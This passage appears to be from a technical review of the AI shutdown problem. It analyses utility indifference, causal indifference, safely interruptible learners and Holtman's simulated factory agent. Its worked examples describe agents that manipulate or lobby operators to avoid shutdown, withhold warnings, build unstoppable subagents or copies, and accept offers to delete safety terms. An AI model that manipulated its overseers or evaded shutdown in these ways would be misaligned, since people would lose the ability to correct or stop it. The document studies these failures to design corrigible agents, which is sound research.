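The do-operator in the definition of obedience extends it to requests that people would never make. Vigilance is a condition on the human, but the agent can destroy it, for example with a false report. Vigilance is judged by average outcomes under the agent's real policy, so a person who relies on a false report is no longer vigilant, however good the report looked.

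An agent can leave people worse off than if nobody had built it, even when its operator is vigilant and the agent is obedient. Suppose an agent has made a town's electricity depend on it, so that keeping it running is worth −50 to the people and shutting it down is worth −100. A vigilant operator would rightly leave it on, and an obedient agent would do as it was told. The caution condition rules out this case because it requires shutdown to be worth at least 0.

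An agent that meets all three conditions is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that it is beneficial. Whenever stopping is better, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and the obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human's average utility is therefore no lower than it would be if the agent always stopped, and by the caution condition, always stopping gives an average of at least 0.

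*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that this standard is stronger than its own, which requires only that an agent eventually shut down. An agent could meet the weaker standard while resisting for a time or interfering with the decision.

Carey and Everitt's conditions are weaker than the five desiderata in another respect. They let a vigilant human ask for shutdown far more often than necessary, and they don't stop the agent from provoking those requests, which Thorstad also permits. The indifferent agent's lottery scheme breaks the third desideratum, but the extra button presses break none of Carey and Everitt's conditions. The scheme fails on caution because shutting the agent down doesn't bring back the $1,000.

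### When would utility indifference be enough?

Carey and Everitt give four conditions under which utility indifference produces something close to shutdown instructability (Proposition 16). They set U_S to 0 if the system shuts down and −k if it doesn't, for a sufficiently large k.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any first decision that maximises U_N given no request leaves the human vigilant | The agent manipulates people, as a means to raising the average or as a by-product | Talking programmers out of pressing after an alarming success |
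| 2. After any such first decision, the agent can still obey every request that actually arises | The agent loses the ability to stop its machines | The crane software with no stop routine |
| 3. Under every policy, a request and the absence of one are both possible | The compensation is undefined | Holtman's factory agent, which knew exactly when people would press |
| 4. Under every policy, shutdown leaves the human at or above the neutral baseline on average | Shutdown comes too late or does harm | The lottery ticket; the broken cooling pump |

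In the proof, vigilance follows from condition 1 and caution from condition 4. Condition 3 makes the averages in f well defined. Condition 2 guarantees that an obedient response is available, and the penalty k is large enough that the agent chooses it.

The table shows two kinds of shutdown neglect. When the cranes have no stop routine, the system doesn't shut down, so obedience fails. When the pump is broken, the plant shuts down and then explodes, so obedience holds but caution fails. Checking only whether an agent stops on command would miss the second kind.

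The table has no row for the corroded wire between the button and the agent. In Carey and Everitt's model, unlike the 2015 one, a request counts whether or not the agent receives it. Suppose people ask for shutdown on 30% of days, normal operation is worth 100, stopping gives no U_N, and k is 1,000. With a dead wire, the agent can't tell which days those are. Leaving out f, which is the same either way, carrying on is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops every day. Its average U_N on days without a request is then 0, against almost 100 with a working wire, so it has good reason to repair the wire. The agent has this incentive only if k is large and the designers can tie the utility function to what people asked for instead of what the agent saw.

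The proposition is a weak defence of utility indifference because its conditions assume most of what the designers wanted the method to provide. Condition 1, which Carey and Everitt call a "bridging assumption", is that an agent indifferent to the request won't spoil the human's judgement. Condition 4 covers every policy open to the agent, so it holds only if no gamble, however reckless, would make shutdown harmful on average. The conditions are more useful for diagnosis, because someone who proposes an indifferent agent for a particular job can check which one is most likely to fail there.

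Even with all four conditions in place, the agent is only weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it obeys the requests that actually occur. For example, if a plant's operators press the button only on weekdays, the agent could run an uninterruptible process on Sundays and never disobey anyone. The process would keep running if someone did press the button on a Sunday.

### If people change their minds

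That gap matters because of non-obstruction, a property that Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 as the reason to want corrigible agents. An agent is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it running as they would by shutting it down, even if their goals and instructions changed. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this.

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 confirms much of that suggestion. It shows that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goals and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The proof that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction repeats the proof that shutdown instructable agents are beneficial. To prove the converse, Carey and Everitt show that for any lapse, however rare, there is a set of human goals under which it is disastrous. Suppose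 an agent is normally worth 10 but would ignore one request in 10,000. If people's goals changed so that this one case was worth −1,000,000, the agent's average value would be about −90, and they would have done better to switch it off.

The equivalence leaves out caution. Non-obstruction compares keeping the agent on only with shutting it down. The agent that has made the town's electricity depend on it therefore passes, because keeping it on scores −50 and shutting it down scores −100.

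It also distinguishes an agent that does what people want from one they control. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot may manipulate its user into asking for the wrong thing. Because it knows how it distorted the request, it infers what the user really wants and does the opposite of what they say. The chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but a user who came to care only about being obeyed would score −1 with it and 0 without it.

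An indifferent agent can satisfy all four conditions of Proposition 16 and still not meet the requirements of Theorem 14, because the theorem requires the agent to obey even requests that nobody has yet had a reason to make. In the plant with the uninterruptible Sunday process, the operators are safe as long as their preferences stay the same, but a shutdown button is supposed to protect them if their preferences change.

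### Later uses and objections

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, extends the three conditions to a game in which neither the person nor the AI sees everything. Nayebi's design guarantees obedience. If the person is also vigilant and shutdown is not harmful on average, he can use Carey and Everitt's result to show that the person benefits. He also proves that a corrigible policy can have negative value for people and that a beneficial policy can be incorrigible. The first of these cases fits the diagram, in which an agent can act correctly at D1, D2 and S and still leave U below 0 because the person never asked it to stop.

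Nayebi objects that the earlier work is hard to use because it assumes access to an explicit baseline for human utility. Carey and Everitt raise a similar difficulty. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. The definitions therefore serve as standards for judging other methods rather than as instructions for building an agent.

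*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises causal influence diagrams for modelling one agent in an otherwise random environment, when real agents deal with people who adjust their goals. The criticism applies here because Carey and Everitt deliberately make the human's request a chance node. If programmers learned that their agent gets itself shut down after bad luck, they would start to treat presses of the shutdown button differently, and the agent could anticipate that. A diagram with a single decision-maker leaves out this exchange, though it would take further argument to show that including it helps the indifferent agent.

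*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, calls the graphical tests descriptive because they identify, from a causal graph, what an agent has an incentive to do. The paper instead aims to install an incentive in a running system and measure whether behaviour changes, since an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For a system with no explicit utility function, researchers would have to make that measurement before they could trust a diagram of its incentives.

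## Does it help to reason about the button as a causal intervention?

The indifferent agent builds the arm because the absence of a press is evidence about the coin. It would not be evidence if the agent's formula instead supposed that someone outside the situation was holding the button up. Work on this idea started with simpler changes that kept the conditional averages.

### Fixed weights and the asteroid

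The fixed-weight design from Arbital, whose agent treats the button as an outcome pump, does without the compensation f. The agent maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | not Press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | Press; a]

Changing the chance of a press no longer changes the weights, so the agent has no reason to do it. But each average is still conditional on whether the button is pressed. An example on Arbital involves an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose a miss is worth 100 and a strike 0 under both utility functions, and the weights are 0.75 for no press and 0.25 for a press. If the agent leaves the button alone, it scores 1. Now suppose it commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. Every outcome without a press is then a miss, and the agent scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75. It acts as if the commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

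The commitment also removes the agent's reason to use real remedies. Suppose the agent could launch a rocket that would cut the chance of a strike to 30%. Launching the rocket alone scores 70, so the agent prefers the commitment. Once it has made the commitment, launching the rocket adds nothing to its score.

### Looking for a stable action

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested using the true chance of a press as the weight, while treating that chance as fixed whenever the agent compares actions. Arbital first sets out a simplified version with the ordinary conditional averages. An action a0 is stable if no other action a scores higher than a0 on

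P(not Press; a0) × E[U_N | not Press; a] + P(Press; a0) × E[U_S | Press; a]

The asteroid defeats this rule as well. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% chance of a press.

1. Treating the 10% as fixed, the agent scores 90 by committing to press if the asteroid strikes. But that commitment makes the true chance of a press 99%.
2. With 99% as the fixed weight, the same commitment scores only 1. The opposite commitment, to press if the asteroid misses, scores 99. That one makes the true chance of a press 1%.
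3. With 1% as the fixed weight, the commitment to press after a strike scores 99, and the agent is back where it started.

Neither commitment is stable. If these were the agent's only two plans, it could settle on a coin toss between them. The chance of a press would then be 50%, so both plans would score 50, but the asteroid would still strike 99 times in 100.

### Ignoring the effect through one channel

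The actual proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016), replaces the conditional averages with the do-operation. It considers two actions drawn from the agent's policy. The first determines how likely a press is, and the second determines everything else, with the button set from outside to whatever state the first draw produced. A policy is optimal if no change to the second draw would raise expected utility while the first stays the same. An optimal policy always exists if the agent may randomise.

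Taylor and Olah illustrate this with a game in which people press the button if the agent makes ten paperclips.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility with the button held up | Utility with the button held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

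No single action is optimal. If the agent destroys the button, for example, no press follows, and it would have done better to make ten paperclips if the button had been held up. The only optimal policy is to shut down at once half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. With a 50% chance of a press, shutting down and making ten paperclips each score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. So the agent doesn't tamper with the button, as intended.

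The policy still performs badly. When the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and when it makes paperclips, somebody does press it. Both outcomes are worth 0. The agent expects 5 but always gets 0, because it scores its actions as if they had no effect on whether the button is pressed.

A longer version of the game has ten steps, and people press the button once there are eight paperclips. One reader worked out that the agent should shut down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise make paperclips until somebody presses the button. The agent calculates that this policy is worth about 5.6, but it is actually worth about 1.1. Arbital raises a similar doubt about the proposal, which is that the agent may assign the actual world a probability of zero, or close to it, because it ignores the real correlation between the button and everything else.

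*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a variant that takes the chance of a press from a policy fixed in advance. A reader objected that the fixed policy might never alarm anyone, and then the real agent would be sure that nobody would press the button and would ignore it. Three years later another reader showed that the variant is still vulnerable to the lottery trick. The variant fixes the chance of a press but still conditions on the press when it works out what follows, so the do-operation has to cover both parts of the calculation.

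### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt use a simpler formula, which they call causal indifference and credit to Taylor. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(not Press)] + E[U_S | do(Press)]

The formula has no compensation term and no probability of a press. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) gives a physical version of it that uses a hidden three-sided die. On one very unlikely face, an invisible mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. On another, equally unlikely, the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent receives U_N only if the first face comes up and U_S only if the second does. Its own pushing or blocking makes no difference in those cases, so it has no reason to do either. However, it can see the button but not the die, so it has a reason to watch the button and to put off important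 decisions until it knows which way the button has gone.

The formula deals with the earlier counterexamples as follows.

| Example | Action | U_N, button held up | U_S, button held down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Watch | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Coin | Build the arm | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cooling pump | Test the pump | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cooling pump | Skip the test | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | −999,899.99 |
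| Cranes | Write the stop routine | 499.8 | 0 | 499.8 |
| Cranes | Leave it out | 500 | −10,000 | −9,500 |

The agent gains nothing from the arm and would not build it if doing so used any resources. The agent's commitments don't change the chance that the asteroid strikes, and Fallenstein's lottery ticket is worth ten cents again. In the other two examples, the agent prefers the careful action because the formula has no subtracted term to cancel the damage that carelessness does under U_S. The formula also gives an answer when people are certain to press the button, where the 2015 compensation was undefined.

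*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, whose author found the same method independently, adds a case like the corroded wire. In it, Yudkowsky's cauldron robot has a stop button that won't work until somebody mends a circuit breaker. An indifferent robot would see no reason to spend time on the repair. A robot that plans as if an outside force will press the button with probability 50% will give up a little utility to mend the breaker. This works only if the designers apply the do-operation to the button itself, because the breaker would make no difference if they applied it to the signal that reaches the robot.

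The designers again have to get the scale of U_S right, and the real chance of a press again has no effect on what the agent does. An agent whose programmers switch it off every evening would still start jobs that produce results at midnight, because half of its formula covers the case where the button stays up. An agent whose button people press once a century would prepare for a press as thoroughly as one whose button they press daily.

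### Proposition 17

Carey and Everitt prove that under two conditions causal indifference makes an agent shutdown instructable, meaning that it is obedient and cautious and leaves the human vigilant. They again set U_S to 0 if the system shuts down and −k if it doesn't.

1. For every large enough k, the policies that score highest leave the human vigilant, and shutting down under them is on average no worse for the human than the neutral baseline.
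2. At least one obedient policy exists.

The second condition is much weaker than its counterpart for utility indifference. Under utility indifference, every first decision that was best for U_N had to leave the agent able to obey, since nothing in the agent's score would steer it away from one that didn't. Here a single obedient policy is enough, because the score penalises disobedient ones. A request and its absence no longer both have to be possible, and caution has to hold only for the policies the agent might choose, not for every reckless policy available to it.

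The proof depends on choosing a large enough k. Suppose expected U_N always lies between −500 and 500, and every disobedient policy ignores a shutdown request at least 1% of the time. With k above 100,000, any disobedient policy loses more than 1,000 through U_S and scores below −500. An obedient policy loses nothing through U_S and scores at least −500, so the agent chooses an obedient one.

The conclusion is also stronger, because it covers requests that people would never make. Under do(Press), a request can arrive on a Sunday, so the agent's score would include the penalty for the plant's uninterruptible Sunday process.

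Vigilance remains an assumption, and Carey and Everitt describe the first conditions of the two propositions as essentially equivalent on this point.

### When manipulation pays for itself

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 violates that assumption. A person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on. Their request accurately reflects what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may not ask it to stop even when they want it to. The normal utility function includes a small reward, γ, for the manipulation itself. The agent could be, for example, a chatbot whose designers reward it for holding people's attention, which it does best by flattering them.

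The manipulative policy scores γ + 1 + β under causal indifference, where β is a positive weight on the shutdown goal. Without the manipulation the score would be γ lower, so the agent manipulates however small γ is. Utility indifference leads to the same choice. After the manipulation, the agent does exactly what the person asks.

Carey and Everitt put the person's payoff at −4 when the agent carries on against their wishes, and the average payoff at −1/4. These figures agree if the manipulation works half the time and the remaining cases are worth 1 on average:

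| What the person wants | Does the manipulation work? | Request | Payoff to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | No | Shut down | 1 |
| Shutdown | Yes | None | −4 |
| Carry on | No | None | 1 |
| Carry on | Yes | None | 1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is (1 − 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = −1/4, and the person would have done better to shut the agent down from the start.

The do-operation removes only the reward that reaches the agent through the request. An agent that flattered people only to keep them from pressing the button would gain nothing by it under do(not Press), because the button stays unpressed whatever the agent does. The chatbot's reward for attention doesn't pass through the request, so the do-operation leaves it in place.

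A comment on the online post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* runs into the same difficulty. The commenter proposes causal indifference with adjustable weights, set by how worried the designers are, and reports that the method handles the asteroid. The motivating example is an AI that has to make people more intelligent, either by running careful studies or by releasing a virus that works sooner but also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The commenter attributes the problem to the virus's effect on the button. But the virus raises intelligence sooner even if somebody keeps the button from being pressed, so U_N also favours it under do(not Press). The proposed agent would refrain from releasing the virus only if U_S happened to penalise it heavily enough.

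### Silence about bad news

A vigilant person needs information, and causal indifference gives the agent no reason to supply any. Suppose the chemical plant's reactor is overheating in a way that only the agent can detect. A warning would lead the operators to press the button, but sending it would lower U_N by 0.01. The warning could help only by changing what the operators request, and the formula leaves out that effect, so the agent keeps quiet. Lies and warnings both work by changing what people ask for, so designers who remove the agent's motive to lie about the button also remove its motive to warn.

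*Corrigibility Transformation* has the same gap, though its design is different. It scores each action as if the agent could refuse a change of goal without losing anything, then adds a small bonus for accepting the change. Its author, Rubi Hudson, says the goal the designers start from must itself cover keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless.

### Planning for a button that fails

Taylor describes two problems with the method and traces both to the die. The agent cares only about the rare cases in which a hidden mechanism controls the button, so it holds odd beliefs about how the button relates to the people around it. One result is that the agent will take bad bets on whether somebody will press the button.

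Yudkowsky pointed out that this approach also creates a new motive for manipulation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will try to press the button, and they will bomb the agent if the button doesn't go down. Normal operation is worth 100 and being bombed is worth 0. With the button held up, U_N averages 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. If the agent could make people too trusting to use bombs by lowering its payoff by 5, its average would be 95, so it manipulates them. Taylor considers asking people not to resist if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic. The 2015 formula doesn't create this motive as long as the button is reliable, because in the outcomes without a press nobody tried to press it.

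Because the agent ignores the link between the button and its causes, it also ignores warnings that the button will be pressed. A reader of Taylor and Olah's post gives an example where the agent sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth, say, 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. An agent that used what it saw of the coin could average 2.5. The causal agent treats the press as unconnected to the coin, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. The robot with the circuit breaker would similarly ignore a hand moving towards its stop button and react only when the button went down.

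One commenter said that this was the intended behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button. The reader wanted an agent that would treat signs of an approaching shutdown as evidence that its goal was wrong, and start shutting down safely early. An agent that waits for the press will obey it, but an early start could matter a lot on a construction site that takes days to make safe.

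### The stop-button debate

*Stop button*, an online post that proposes a causal solution, intervenes on whether people try to press the button rather than on the button itself. Half of the agent's utility is the value of its normal goal if, counterfactually, nobody tries to press the button. The other half is a reward for being shut down by a press if, counterfactually, somebody does. The post proposes training the agent in simulations where people are made to try to press the button, or not to, whatever the agent does. Nothing the agent did in training would affect whether people wanted to stop it, so it should never learn to manipulate them.

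A critic asked how an agent that reasons about the button as a causal intervention would treat a real person. Suppose its prospects are so poor that being shut down would be worth more to it. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because it counts a wish to press only if an intervention imposed that wish. Later it starts building something lethal, and people really do want to stop it. By the same reasoning it could lock the doors, because its own actions, not an intervention, caused that wish.

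The author replied that an agent can't sense whether a wish is counterfactual and has to go by what people do. Training would include runs in which the agent had started to build a locked lair and people then tried to stop it. A policy of locking the doors would score badly in those runs. This answers the objection to the extent that the training covers the situation.

The critic also argued that the real world differs from every training run because people's wishes there depend on what the agent does. A capable agent would notice that neither intervention was in force. Its utility function would then give no definite values for its situation, and it might defend itself while it waited for an intervention to begin. The author answered that an agent trained only on imposed wishes would never come to believe it could influence them. The critic thought it would infer this from everything else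 it had learned about the world, much as humans invented condoms although evolution never rewarded them for doing so.

This objection is about what training produces, so it doesn't apply to an agent built to maximise Carey and Everitt's formula directly. Because its designers would have written the do-operations into its goal, the agent could know that its actions alarm people and still give that fact no weight.

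The critic also pointed out that the agent could build a copy of itself that isn't linked to the button, press its own button, and let the copy pursue the normal goal. The author conceded this and thought a solution would need a separate way to limit the agent's effect on the world. Carey and Everitt's version penalises the copy, but only if the designers can define shutdown in U_S to include subagents.

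## Do later indifference designs for agents that act over many steps avoid the flaws?

The 2015 formula sets the compensation right after the agent's first action, before anyone knows how the coin will land. An agent that acts over many steps can instead calculate the compensation when the button is pressed. Armstrong (2015) proposed compensation of this kind in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, as part of work on the wider problem of how an agent can learn new values while still acting on its old ones.

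### Paying when the goal changes

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cake and death are equally likely to be what it ought to value, and it can ask its programmer which is right. Suppose it judges its later behaviour by its present, evenly split values. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time, worth 0.5 × 1, and cause three deaths half the time, worth 0.5 × 3, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

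If the agent judges its later behaviour by the values it will hold by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1 and it again prefers ignorance. Armstrong's remedy is a rule that no action may change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to a given set of values being correct, whatever other facts it takes into account. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that obeys this rule, so he turned to indifference as a rougher substitute.

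In this version, the agent has utility function u until it receives a signal to change to v. It then receives

v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the change fails]

The change can fail because the signal passes through a random device that very rarely blocks it permanently, much like the quantum event in Armstrong's 2010 proposal.

If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm sends the signal. The agent then calculates what u would be worth if the device blocked the signal, which is 0 because the coin has already landed tails. The arm therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin. If the payment used what the agent expected before the toss, it would be 5 and the arm would score 7.5. Calculating the payment after the outcome is settled therefore removes the incentive to gamble, including on Fallenstein's lottery ticket.

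It doesn't remove shutdown neglect. The formula still subtracts whatever the agent expects from v, so the chemical plant's agent would again skip the pump test. Armstrong proves that the agent is indifferent between any actions that affect only v. He accepts that the agent will therefore sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it. In a footnote, he adds that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values and could build subagents without it. He thinks a small change to the method might fix this, but he doesn't supply one.

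### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke compare several ways of making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to control the event. In their example, a robot at a concert decides at the door which guests get the wristband that marks them as adults, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly shows whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which lowers its reward by 1. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human inspector will check the guest, correct any mistake and deduct 1 from the robot's reward. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without.

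With the door penalties alone, the robot would go by appearance, which loses an average of only 1/300 per guest. With the bar rewards added, it gives everyone a wristband. An inspector catches it doing this with one guest in 200, so it scores 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99 per guest. If it went by appearance, half the guests would end up with wristbands and it would score 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.50.

The **policy counterfactual** replaces the event that the guest has a wristband with the event that the guest would have had one if the robot had always asked for identification. The new event depends only on the guest's age, so handing out extra wristbands no longer earns the robot any reward. The robot gives wristbands to guests who look like adults and serves those it believes to be adults.

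The actual wristband then matters only as evidence. If an inspector wrongly took one from a guest the robot knew was an adult, the robot would still serve the guest. A shutdown button designed this way would make the agent respond to what people would have asked for if it had followed some default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use for giving people actual control.

The **causal counterfactual** keeps that control. The robot earns 1 for serving an adult whom an inspector has checked, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. It can't influence anyone's age or who is checked, so it gains nothing at the bar from handing out extra wristbands. A guest who still has a wristband can't be a checked minor, because the inspector would have removed it, so serving that guest can only help. By the same reasoning, serving a guest without one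 can only hurt. The robot therefore decides whom to serve by the wristbands guests are actually wearing.

In the version that uses effective disbelief, the robot's whole reward counts only if an inspector checks the guest. The robot acts as if inspectors check everyone, so it expects to lose any wristband it gives to a minor.

| Method | What the bar reward depends on | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
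| Policy counterfactual | Whether the guest would have a wristband under a default policy | A sensible default policy, and a model of what would happen under it |
| Causal counterfactual | The guest's age, counted only after an inspection | A chance of inspection that the robot can't change and never rules out |
| Effective disbelief | The wristband, counted only after an inspection | An inspection whose chance the robot can't change |

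The inspector plays the same role as the hidden die in Taylor's version of causal indifference, and creates a similar weakness. If the robot found out that nobody had inspected a guest, then under either of the last two methods it would have no reason to follow the rules with that guest. This can't happen in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, because a robot that hasn't been penalised can never be sure there was no inspection.

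Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "seamless transition", which is close to Armstrong's payment. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives the most it could still have earned under the door rewards, minus what it now expects to earn at the bar. This cancels the value of extra wristbands. However, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no incentive to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected bar earnings, to give the agent a small stake in keeping the correction.

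The stake has to be very small. If the robot kept a fraction ε of its bar earnings, giving a wristband to a guest who looked like a minor would earn it about 0.99ε and add 1/300 to its penalties. If ε were above about 0.0034, it would give everyone a wristband again.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Many real systems learn from rewards by trial and error and have no explicit utility function for designers to correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, applies indifference to such reinforcement learners. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the designers wanted it to go out.

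"Safely Interruptible Agents" first proposes that an interruption take over the robot's behaviour instead of changing its surroundings. The learning algorithm then treats the stop as the robot's own choice. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Interruptions have to fail occasionally so that the agent can keep exploring, but the chance of failure can shrink towards zero.

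Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. After each action, the Q-learning algorithm updates its estimate of that action's value using the reward it just received and the value of the best action available next, so the update is the same even if a person then forces the agent to do something else. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate of the actions that led up to them.

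Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a small example where an agent can earn 0.9 at every step in one place, or 1 at every step by going through a place where people may interrupt it. If each step's reward is worth half as much as the last, the better route is worth 2 without interruptions and the lower-reward option is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the better route is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes them into account avoids it. Sarsa ends up avoiding that route, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it as if the agent had taken the next action it would have chosen itself, instead of the one people imposed.

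This is utility indifference in another form. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the fix to Sarsa is equivalent to a corrective reward, proportional to the value of the action the agent would have taken minus the value of the action it was made to take. For Q-learning the correction is always zero.

*Interruptibility*, a wiki entry on GreaterWrong that Yudkowsky edited, describes one part of corrigibility as the requirement that an agent not learn to avoid interruptions after being interrupted. It argues that Q-learning and Sarsa meet this requirement because of a kind of "blindness". Q-learning assumes that it will always take the best available action, so it can't represent being interrupted. Sarsa could learn about interruptions, but it is easy to make it overlook them. The entry predicts that a generally intelligent system would not usually have this blindness, because it could work out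 that being shut down means achieving less. The analysis also leaves out agents that can modify themselves.

Orseau and Armstrong's method corrects what an agent learns from interruptions it has experienced. An agent that read about its off-switch in a manual could plan around it before anyone had used it, so there would be no experience to correct. This limits their result but doesn't contradict anything they proved.

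Ignoring interruptions is also a problem when people want the agent to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people interrupt at 2 a.m. every night and that should leave its work in good order. They say this case may need "a completely different solution".

### A factory agent that sees the press coming

Holtman's design removes both kinds of blindness. The agent in his simulated car factory knows when people will press the button. Its reward function is also part of the simulation, so the agent or anything else there can change it.

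The factory runs for 25 time steps, and people press the button after step 6 unless the agent lobbies them. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. The agent makes ten cars per step and can give up one of them to lobby, which moves the press earlier or later by an amount Holtman calls the agent's lobbying power. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press at every power above zero. At a power of 1.5 or more, it delayed the press for the whole run, and at 5 it had to lobby only once every five steps to do so.

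Holtman first tried to remove the agent's incentive to influence when the button is pressed by changing the value of an electric car after the press. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent lobbied for a later press when the value was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. It didn't lobby when the value was exactly 2.0. This approach has the same flaw as a fixed payoff for shutting down. If people chose the value only when they pressed the button, the agent would lobby them about it.

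Following Armstrong, Holtman has the agent calculate the balance at the moment of the press:

payment = (what an agent with the normal goal would earn from now on) − (what an agent with the post-press goal would earn from now on)

Neither part is conditional on whether anyone presses the button, so both are defined even when a press is certain. With this compensation, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five powers Holtman tested, from 0.2 to 5. It also judged the gamble with the arm by its odds. It refused at a 30% or 40% chance of winning, was indifferent at 50%, and accepted at 60% and 70%. When it accepted, it also built the arm, because the simulation bundled the two and the arm took no resources.

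The agent still doesn't account for a possible button press when it invests. In one run, it stopped production at step 6 to build a faster petrol line, and people pressed the button before the new line had made any cars.

The penalty Holtman adds to the normal goal, which led the agent to protect its electric line, also affects the machines the agent builds. In another test, the agent could build a second petrol line run by a subagent, with or without a stop function, at the same cost. With the payment alone, it was indifferent between the two. With the penalty, it included the stop function. After a press, an unstoppable line would make ten unwanted cars per step, worth −20, while the main line could earn only 10. An agent pursuing the post-press goal would then fall short of the required minimum, which triggers the penalty.

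This protection covers only what the post-press goal measures. Holtman points out that it would not cover a subagent that makes petrol engines, because the goal counts only finished cars.

### What Holtman proves

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five of the 2015 desiderata and his own sixth, but the support for them varies.

| Desideratum | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down on a press | Proof that the agent acts exactly like one with the post-press goal | The three conditions below |
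| 2 and 3. Neither prevent nor cause a press | Argument and simulation | Tampering must use up resources, and the normal goal must contain no reason of its own to touch the button |
| 4. Build only agents that obey shutdown | Simulation for machines doing the main task; proof that the agent has a reason to preserve its post-press goal | For machines doing other tasks, an expectation about how advanced agents behave |
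| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof, with an exception for the penalty | The three conditions below |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown needs | The penalty | A world that isn't hostile to this aim |

The proofs assume that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. They also assume that how the reward functions score events and how the rest of the world behaves don't depend on which reward function is installed in the agent.

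The first condition fails if something in the world can destroy the reward function or give the agent an incentive to change it. Holtman simulates a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the compensation term from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button being pressed. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. Designers can increase the offer needed to corrupt such an agent, but a large enough offer will always succeed.

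Without the third condition, the agent can build a device that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production if that function contains only the post-press goal. Holtman discovered this when he couldn't complete the proof. The device never acts in reality, because the agent's actual reward function combines both goals with the compensation term. But it does act in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate the amount to subtract.

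Suppose that when the button is pressed, petrol production would have been worth 100 and electric production is worth 60. The payment should be 100 − 60 = 40, for a total of 100. With the device in place, the imagined electric production is worth 0, so the payment rises to 100 and the agent collects 160. It then lobbies for an earlier press. The flaw comes from subtracting the value of the post-press goal, which Arbital had warned about. Holtman fixes this by giving the imagined agent the same installed reward function as the real one, so the device has no difference to detect. The proof then needs only a version of the first condition.

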